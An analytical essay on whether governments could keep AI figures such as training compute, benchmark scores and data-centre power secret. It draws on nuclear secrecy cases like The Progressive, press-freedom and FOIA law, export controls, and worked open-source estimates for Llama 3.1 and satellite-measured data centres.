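*AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University analysis by Zhang and Henderson, applies the Atomic Energy Act to AI models. They think a court would very likely treat a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon as an unlawful communication of Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled it from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If a developer releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the weights themselves might be Restricted Data as soon as training embeds the information in them.

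The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own published warnings about nuclear risk could help the government prove that the developer had such reason. This could discourage companies from announcing worrying nuclear capabilities.

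These rules apply to nuclear information, not to AI figures in general, and Congress has passed no "born secret" law for AI. A statement that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, or solved 71% of a set of hacking tasks, contains no data about nuclear weapons or materials. The closest case would be a test of a model's nuclear knowledge. The questions and the model's answers might be Restricted Data, but readers would normally learn nothing about weapon design from the percentage it got right.

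### The *Progressive* case

Zhang and Henderson rely heavily on the government's 1979 lawsuit against *The Progressive*. Bostrom and colleagues use the same magazine to show how one publisher can release what others keep secret. According to Quist, the lawsuit is the only time the government has gone to court to enforce Restricted Data rules against a private party that refused to comply.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The department obtained a copy of his article before the magazine printed it. On 2 March 1979 government officials met the editors and told them the article contained Restricted Data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily uncover such an important secret.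 The government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, but the magazine refused. On 9 March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already available to any diligent reader. The government admitted that some of the material was public but insisted that a core of it had never been published. It also argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time, which is the compilation argument applied to a private author. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government, saying that the public literature didn't contain the design Morland described.

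In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government on 28 March. He found that the article contained concepts he couldn't find in public sources, and added that putting public facts together takes skill. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires large factories and many scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

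Warren thought wrongly allowing publication would be the worse mistake, because it could result in nuclear war, while a later court could correct a wrongful ban. He therefore issued a preliminary injunction, to last until a full trial. An encyclopedia entry, *U.S. v. The Progressive*, quotes the injunction's terms, which covered whatever the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data in the article. This gave the government, which had brought the lawsuit, a large say in what the magazine could print.

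Meanwhile, other people looked for the secret, including Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who researched the subject in the public libraries of Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois. In a June interview with MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, Knoll said the injunction stopped him from confirming or denying what others had published. He found it hard even to explain the case to the public.

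The government's position weakened in May, when Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It contained detailed information about hydrogen bombs. The government replied that it had declassified the report by mistake, and took it off the shelves. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused in June, and did not accept that the mistake had put the information in the public domain.

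The magazine appealed, and three judges in Chicago heard the case on 13 September. Three days later a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied hydrogen bombs as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

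Because the government withdrew, the appeals court never decided whether Restricted Data can lawfully include what a private person pieces together from public sources. The encyclopedia entry's conclusion that the government "ultimately lost the legal war" therefore describes the outcome of the case, not a settled point of law. Warren's opinion remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts do not have to follow, so Zhang and Henderson's prediction about liability is less certain than they suggest.

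### Stopping or punishing publication

Warren's order was a prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government must overcome that presumption. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a very narrow exception in wartime, for example to stop the publication of troop movements. In 1971 it refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers. Two justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

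Warren gave three reasons for treating the hydrogen bomb article differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment, and the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited what *The Progressive* wanted to publish. A government trying to suppress a training compute total could perhaps argue that the number was recent, but it would have no equivalent statute. It would also struggle to prove immediate and irreparable damage, because the number would help only a rival that already had chips, data and engineers.

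Punishing someone after publication is easier, but prosecutors still face limits when the publisher obtained the information lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a report that a sheriff's department left in its press room. Florida law prohibited this, but the Supreme Court overturned the judgment against the newspaper, partly because the government itself had made the report available. If the Constitution protects publishing that name, it probably also protects republishing a chip total that an agency has posted on its website. The Court has never said exactly how this reasoning applies to classified information.

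The penalties in the Obama administration's classification order apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, so they don't cover a reader who saved a public file. The Espionage Act of 1917 is broader and can apply to anyone who deliberately passes national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. But in *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court in New York threw out the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aviation industry from magazines, catalogues and similar sources and sent them to Germany. The judges held that the law didn't cover information that anyone willing to look could lawfully find. An analyst who estimates training compute from building permits and press releases has an even stronger case, since analysts usually aren't working for a hostile government.

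European courts have ruled more directly on whether governments can suppress information that is already public, in cases about *Spycatcher*, a book that Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban. In 1988 Britain's highest court refused to stop newspapers from reporting the book's contents, because its publication abroad had already ended the secrecy. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights went further, accepting the original temporary injunctions but ruling that keeping them in place after the book's American publication in July 1987 had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression.

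### Official acknowledgement

When someone uses the Freedom of Information Act to request secret government records whose contents are widely known, courts ask whether the government has officially acknowledged the information. If it has, the government can no longer withhold it on the grounds of secrecy. A newspaper report or a leak doesn't oblige the government to release the records, and under the classification order, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify anything.

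The standard test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1990. An earlier disclosure prevents an agency from withholding requested information only if the disclosure was official and documented, matches the request, and is as specific as the request. If an official had publicly stated that a military model took "more than 10^26 operations" to train, and a reporter requested the exact total, the agency could still withhold it because the statement is less specific than the request. A correct estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 from an outside institute wouldn't change this, because the estimate isn't official.

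It also matters which part of the government made the disclosure. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the federal personnel office had told a man in writing that the CIA held records about him, but the same court ruled that only the CIA could officially acknowledge this. The court has distinguished discussion in Congress from disclosure by an agency. The House committee chair's publication of the chip-licence records therefore doesn't necessarily count as acknowledgement by the Commerce Department, even though the public can read the records.

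The test fits the earlier point that confirming an estimate adds information, though it seems artificial when a number has been widely reported. It lets the government withhold that confirmation but gives it no power to suppress the estimate. It also doesn't force the government to publish a company's confidential figure, which a separate exemption for commercial information may protect.

### Export controls

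Export law can restrict information as well as goods. An American company may need a licence to send certain technical data to a foreign customer, or to show it to a foreign employee in the United States. But the Commerce Department's regulations generally exclude unclassified technology and software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. A book in a library or a free page on the internet normally qualifies.

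A public benchmark score is probably outside the rules for two reasons. It is already published, and a percentage usually isn't "technology" because it doesn't tell anyone how to build or operate a model. A training compute total helps a competitor slightly more but is still far from a set of instructions. The government has more power over a model that the developer hasn't released for download. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government used an export-control order in 2026 that led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models. The order restricted the models, but the scores Anthropic had already published remained public information.

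A rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but excluded weights that a developer had published. The department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule.

The government has occasionally tried to use export law after publication. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Within two days people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and the State Department then told the company to remove them while it decided whether they needed a licence. The company complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites, and the lawsuits continued for years. When the Commerce Department took over responsibility for such files in 2020, it added an exception to its rules so that posting them online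 would not free them from control. The rules have no such exception for AI compute or capability figures.

Restrictions on information that is already public would be difficult to enforce even with legal authority. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public technical thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance levels for computing hardware, so that companies can work out whether the rules apply to them. If a government made compute or capability thresholds secret, companies could no longer do this.

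### People with security clearances

People who accept access to classified information give up some of the freedom other readers have. They sign agreements not to disclose the information, and these still bind them after they leave the job. Many must also submit their books, articles and speeches to an agency for review before publication.

The Supreme Court enforced such a duty strictly in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government didn't claim that the book contained anything classified, but the Court still let the government take his profits. An earlier appeals court ruling, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), held that the CIA could not stop a former employee from publishing unclassified information, or classified information that the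 government had officially disclosed.

That protection does not cover leaks. If a newspaper obtained and printed a model's score on the government's classified hacking test, the public could discuss the number, but a former official who helped run the test could not confirm it. The official might even have to submit an article for review if it merely quoted the newspaper. As a result, the people best able to correct a misleading figure can be barred from discussing it.

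Someone with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification. The executive order encourages such challenges and prohibits retaliation for them. The final appeal goes to the same slow panel that hears requests from the public. AI companies whose employees hold clearances will presumably face these restrictions more often. An engineer with a clearance should keep good records of which numbers came from the company and which came from the government.

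### Voluntary review of private research

Where the government had no legal power to stop publication, it has sometimes asked researchers to submit their work voluntarily. It did this with cryptography, the science of codes, after university researchers began making discoveries that the National Security Agency (NSA) had expected to keep to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional engineering society that its members might break export law by discussing their work at international meetings. Researchers protested, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a less hostile arrangement.

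A study group organised by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed in 1981 that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. One member, George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly imposed a patent secrecy order on a cipher device he had invented.

Many authors took part in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, but the agency could not enforce a request not to publish once other people had copies. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for free access to cryptography. Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group, and computers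 around the world copied it automatically. An AI developer that sends an evaluation report to outside experts before asking for a government review would run the same risk.

In biology, the best-known case concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the United States government, made a nonbinding recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta that September, so the redaction would have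 protected only the methods.

The journals were willing to consider redaction if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Countries where bird flu was circulating wanted to know which mutations to look for, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details secret once many people had them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full.

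In late March, the board considered revised versions that explained the risks more clearly, including the fact that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board now voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The reversal shows how hard it is to redact a paper for the public while giving the details to everyone with a good reason to see them. It doesn't prove that the original advice was wrong, because the board had new information and was judging different texts.

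The Dutch government was less willing to rely on advice and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to the American journal. He thought the exemption for basic scientific research covered his work, but applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

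## Attempts to work out withheld figures from open sources

The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers both raised the question of how much a capable outsider could work out without the withheld details. The American government had already tried to answer this question for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. AI analysts face it whenever they estimate a compute total that a developer has kept private, and in a few cases they can compare their estimate with the developer's own figure.

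### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified publications. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because American analysts worried that an unknown number of "Nth countries" might follow France, which had become the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, the physicists had to aim for an explosion large enough that a few such weapons would significantly affect a small country's foreign relations.

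The laboratory took care not to help them by accident. They could use its computers and the unclassified reports in its library, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could reveal by a facial expression that they were on the right track. Livermore had expected the project to take a year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden then briefed officials around the country, and they learned whether the design would have worked only after their last presentation at Livermore. Dobson remembered the weapons designer James Frank telling them that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

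Outsiders can't check that verdict, because the Energy Department still withholds the report's conclusions and most of the design. The Nuclear Museum describes the results as unknown and notes that two experts wrote a critique that redactions have made hard to interpret. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The physicists also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so some of what they learned may have reached them by mistake.

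The department also withholds the list of public works that the physicists read. Anyone can still read those works, but the list would save a would-be bomb designer a lot of searching, which is the danger Bostrom described. The Archive finds it hard to object to special protection for weapon designs, but it has appealed against some of the redactions because it suspects that the department redacted information in one report that it had already released in another.

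The experiment is weaker evidence that withheld figures can be worked out. The physicists needed a design that worked, not one that matched an American design. An analyst who wants a model's training compute has to find one particular number, which depended on the company's decisions about how large to make the model and how long to train it. The analyst can't work out those decisions from physics, but can accept an approximate answer and say how far off it might be.

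### Two formulas tried on one model

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is now far behind the leading models, but it is a good test of estimating training compute from open sources. Meta published nearly everything an estimator needs, along with its own total.

The first formula counts the arithmetic:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* presents the general version of the formula as a rule of thumb that can be inaccurate for unusual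 designs. For a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimator counts only those parameters.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

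The second formula starts from the hardware, like the earlier estimate from a site's power supply:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100 chips and reported a total of 30.84 million chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30% for a large language model when the developer hasn't published a rate.

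| Calculation | Result in FLOP | Difference from Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 | under 1% |
| Chip-hours at 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^25 | 13% lower |
| Chip-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 | 10% higher |
| Chip-hours at 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 | 24% higher |

Using Meta's reported utilisation makes the hardware estimate too high, probably because Meta measured it while training was running smoothly, whereas the chip-hours presumably include time lost to breakdowns. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faults in their memory. Its total for training compute implies an average utilisation of about 35% over all the chip-hours.

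An estimator can make a bigger mistake with the peak speed. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to its data-centre estimates, warns that NVIDIA normally advertises speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the speed again but doesn't apply to most uses. Someone who copied the largest figure from the data sheet would overestimate the total by a factor of four.

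A 24% error makes no legal difference here, because every result in the table is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the Californian threshold of 10^26. It would matter for a model whose true total was 9 × 10^25, because the same error would put the estimate above the Californian threshold.

### What Meta would have to remove

If Meta now decided that its total was sensitive and blacked out 3.8 × 10^25 throughout the report, a reader could recalculate it within a minute from the parameter and token counts. If Meta also blacked out the parameter count, including the "405B" in the model's name, the reader could estimate it from a table of the model's dimensions. The 126 layers contain about 3.19 billion parameters each, or 402 billion together. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add about 4 billion, for a total of roughly 406 billion.

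Blacking out the token count would make the training compute harder to estimate, but the report contains other clues. Meta writes that the run used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters, and that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives about 7.6 × 10^23 operations for that model, and fifty times as much is 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's researchers also calculated that the best model for their compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 4.0 × 10^25, which is 5% too high. The published chip-hours would allow another estimate.

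To keep one number secret, Meta would have to remove the model's dimensions, the size of its training data, the comparison with its predecessor, the planning calculations and the hardware record. Other researchers read the report for those details. Even then, anyone who had downloaded the weights Meta released could still find the dimensions.

The compilation argument holds up well in this example, but it does little to support redaction. If a reviewer hides only the total, readers can still work it out from the inputs, so the redaction achieves almost nothing. Hiding the inputs as well would remove most of the report.

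### When the developer publishes less

Many developers publish only some of the inputs needed to calculate training compute. OpenAI mentioned in a blog post that training its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and reached 30% utilisation, and calculates a total of 8.1 × 10^21 operations. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports training on one chip for one week but doesn't give the number format, and this omission alone leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about four.

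Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much of this guesswork they contain. Each grade stands for a range that should include the true value 90% of the time. The table applies the grades to an invented estimate of 10^26.

| Grade | Typical evidence | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reports the total, or enough details to calculate it | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | The estimator has to guess an important detail | 10^25 to 10^27 |
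| Speculative | The estimator has only plausible ranges for hardware and time | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

A speculative estimate of 10^26 is too uncertain to show whether the model passes the European threshold, let alone the Californian one, because the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom. However, Epoch AI bases the grade on the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and training data, so the compute figure may be more reliable than its label suggests.

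The institute's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without publishing its compute. Epoch AI estimated the compute from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Even this rough figure depended on journalists and their sources, and analysts can't count on people to disclose such details.

When nobody has disclosed a model's training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It combines the results from many benchmarks and checks whether they stay reasonable when some benchmarks are left out. To limit one source of error, it compares a model only with others that use compute about as efficiently. A developer with much better algorithms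 would get the same score from less compute, so the curve would overestimate how much it used.

This method also becomes less reliable as models improve, because the curve is S-shaped and flattens near the top. On a standard S-shaped curve, an increase in score from 98% to 99% moves the estimated exponent about eighteen times as far as an increase from 50% to 51%, so a single badly worded question could change the estimate substantially. Fitting the curve also requires recent models with known compute totals, so each developer that stops publishing its compute makes other developers' compute harder to estimate. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of such studies.

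### Measuring data centres from above

Data-centre power is much easier to estimate because the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI looks for likely sites in company announcements, news reports and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

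Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. Epoch AI has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Analysts multiply this figure by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers. The total for the whole site is about 20% higher for companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 40% higher for most others, because cooling also uses electricity.

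At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Local permits can fill gaps that the images leave. Data centres usually have diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute the air, the owner normally needs a permit that lists their number and capacity. Generator capacity can also mislead an estimator, since some of the largest sites now have much less backup power than they use at their peak. Company statements supply other details, including chip counts, which allow a more reliable calculation than fans do. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources that put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts,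 and chose 147.

The method has failed at least once. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Elsewhere, its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of a reference value. That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI says it adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data. It estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

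In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, with about 946 megawatts for its computers. The 6 November version of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) moved it to second place, behind the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts, and ahead of Abilene, with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking is uncertain, because an error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put Abilene anywhere from about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The ranking also changes quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

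A city that blacked out the total power in a building permit would hide little from anyone who could buy a satellite image. It could still protect details that don't show up in satellite images, such as which hall has the weakest backup supply. Companies can also hide more through the design of their buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

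Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database covered 46% of the world's capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and permits are harder to find in many other countries. A foreign government can probably learn more about American data centres this way than an American analyst can learn about foreign ones. This gives American officials some reason to review local permits before cities post them.

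### Running the test again

Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama 3.1 405B and test it without asking Meta, but their results may not be comparable with Meta's. Meta reports 73.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives 50% on MATH Level 5. Level 5 contains only the hardest problems, so the two scores don't conflict. Differences between harnesses, the software used to run and score the tests, can produce a similar gap even when the problems are the same.

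An outsider can pay for access to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps, and run the test on the company's servers. But the version on sale usually has safety filters, so an ordinary customer can't reproduce a high hacking score that the company measured with the filters off. The developer may also change the model without changing its name. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o from different dates as separate models when it combines scores into its capability index (*Included benchmarks*).

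Outsiders can't run the test on an unreleased model unless the developer invites them. Only an approved group can run it on a restricted model, and members of that group may have agreed not to publish their results. Customers can also lose access. During the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models in 2026, they presumably couldn't check any of the scores that the company had already announced. Some benchmark owners keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and an outsider then needs the owner's help as well.

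Withdrawing a score harms readers more when outsiders can't test the model. Saved copies of the score remain, but the developer no longer confirms it, and readers can't get confirmation elsewhere. Epoch AI's index excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores, so withdrawing one of a model's four scores would remove it from the comparison unless somebody could run another test.

An official who doubts a developer's score for an unreleased model would do more good by arranging a second test than by having the score taken down.

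### The closed models of 2026

The claim that redaction is futile is harder to defend for the leading closed models than for Llama or the data centres. By October 2026, nobody appeared to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year. Unless a developer or an insider had supplied new details, any estimate published since would probably fall into Epoch AI's lower grades and be uncertain by a factor of ten or more in each direction.

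The data-centre estimates don't fill this gap, because an analyst often can't tell who is using a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, its competitor, as the user. One site may also serve several customers, or train one model while running others for the public. Suppose an analyst knows a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 but can only say that a developer used between a quarter and all of it, for 30 to 150 days, at 30% to 50% utilisation. The highest possible compute total is then about 65 times the lowest. The errors would usually partly cancel out, but not enough for the analyst to tell which side of a legal threshold the model is on.

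An analyst can at least calculate a rough ceiling on the compute used to train a model at one site. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips in February 2025. If the whole site had trained one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, using fast 8-bit arithmetic, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. That rules out some exaggerated claims about what a developer could have trained there. But the ceiling is fourteen times the Californian threshold, so it doesn't show whether a particular model crossed that threshold. A developer could also exceed the ceiling by spreading its training over several sites.

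Differences in definition add to the difficulty. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, while Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main compute figure. A correct figure in Epoch AI's database could therefore be lower than the total that counts under the law. To work out that total, an outsider would also need to know how much compute the developer used after the original run, which companies can keep private as easily as the figure for the run itself.

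Epoch AI makes its own compute estimates, but in *Please Report Your Compute* it still asks researchers and engineers to publish their totals consistently, so that others can tell how much of AI's progress comes from more computing and how much from better algorithms. It would have less reason to ask if outsiders could easily work out the totals themselves.

So a developer that never publishes its inputs can keep a training total fairly secret, at least for a while. None of the companies in this example had announced a total, so the example doesn't show that deleting an announced one would restore that secrecy. The lack of an estimate may also mean only that nobody has done the work, not that the public evidence is insufficient. For example, the satellite images and permits were already available before Epoch AI launched its data-centre database, yet Epoch AI described the sites' true capacity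 as having been opaque until then (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*).

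## What happened when governments reviewed released records and strategic numbers

When the United States government decided in 1945 what to tell the public about the atomic bomb, its advisers asked how much competent outsiders could work out on their own. Several times since then, officials have reviewed nuclear and intelligence records that were already public and counted what they removed. The reviewers made many mistakes, even though most of these records were paper files that few people had copied, which made them much easier to withdraw than a figure on a website.

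### What the public could know about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, had his officials start planning their public statements in early 1944. They thought releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive parts secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). Groves asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write a general account of the project, and the government published it two or three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. In the foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more information and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained it without permission would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

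Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives the rules that Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser Richard Tolman wrote for the report. Each item had to pass three tests, and there were two ways to pass each one:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce it from what they knew plus the fact that the project had succeeded.
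- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Smyth left out everything about how to build the bomb. Under the second test, the project's success counts as information, and Quist makes the same point when he calls the bombing of Hiroshima the first declassification of atomic information. Nagasaki was the second, because it revealed that plutonium worked in a bomb. The later Nth Country Experiment was close to the third test, but with fewer scientists and more time.

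Meta's training compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B would easily pass the second test, while the figure for a closed model released in 2026 would probably fail. But Smyth and Tolman wrote their rules for facts that were not yet public, so they never had to consider what withdrawing a published fact would achieve.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a longer-term policy. Tolman's committee of scientists, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, delivered its first report four days after first meeting. The members saw good reasons to control much scientific information closely if war was likely within five or ten years, but they thought such control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

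The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three against. Six of the reasons for release concerned progress in science and technology, including military technology. The other two were that people outside the project already largely knew the information, and that they could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The reasons against were that release could harm military security, the American position in international discussions, and patents.

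The members considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided against it. They may have done so because officials can check whether a fact has appeared in a journal but can only predict whether it will leak, and such a prediction could justify releasing almost anything. Even wide knowledge was only one consideration among several. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told its reviewers that, on certain topics, they could not cite a recent foreign publication as authority for declassifying the same information. Courts later took a similar view of leaks and press reports when they developed the official acknowledgement test.

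The project declassified one document at a time. The head of the organisation that produced a document checked it first, then passed it to a "Responsible Reviewer", a scientist who knew the field. If the two disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. The committee also advised against giving the full list of secret and releasable topics to anyone who didn't need it, because the list would give an overall picture of the project.

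At first the Army blocked publication of anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists complained that the guide was meant to leave details to the reviewers, and the Army relented. The reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI. In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them.

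In August 1946 the senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret even for a year or two did not help the country. Their argument applies better to an AI training method, which another laboratory can discover, than to the total compute used in a training run, which depends on one company's choices.

### The size of the nuclear arsenal

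The United States kept the size of its nuclear arsenal secret throughout the Cold War. In 1994 the Energy Department published the totals for 1945 to 1961. The Obama administration published those for 1962 to 2009 on 3 May 2010, the day Secretary of State Hillary Clinton addressed a United Nations conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon said it released them because openness about stockpiles would help efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and negotiate further reductions. Two outside analysts, Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, had estimated the arsenal at about 5,100 warheads, and the official total was 5,113.

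| Date of the total | Warheads | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 (the peak) | 31,255 | 2010 |
| September 2009 | 5,113 | 2010 |
| September 2017 | 3,822 | 2018 |
| September 2018 | 3,785 | 2021, after a refusal in 2019 |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | 2021 |
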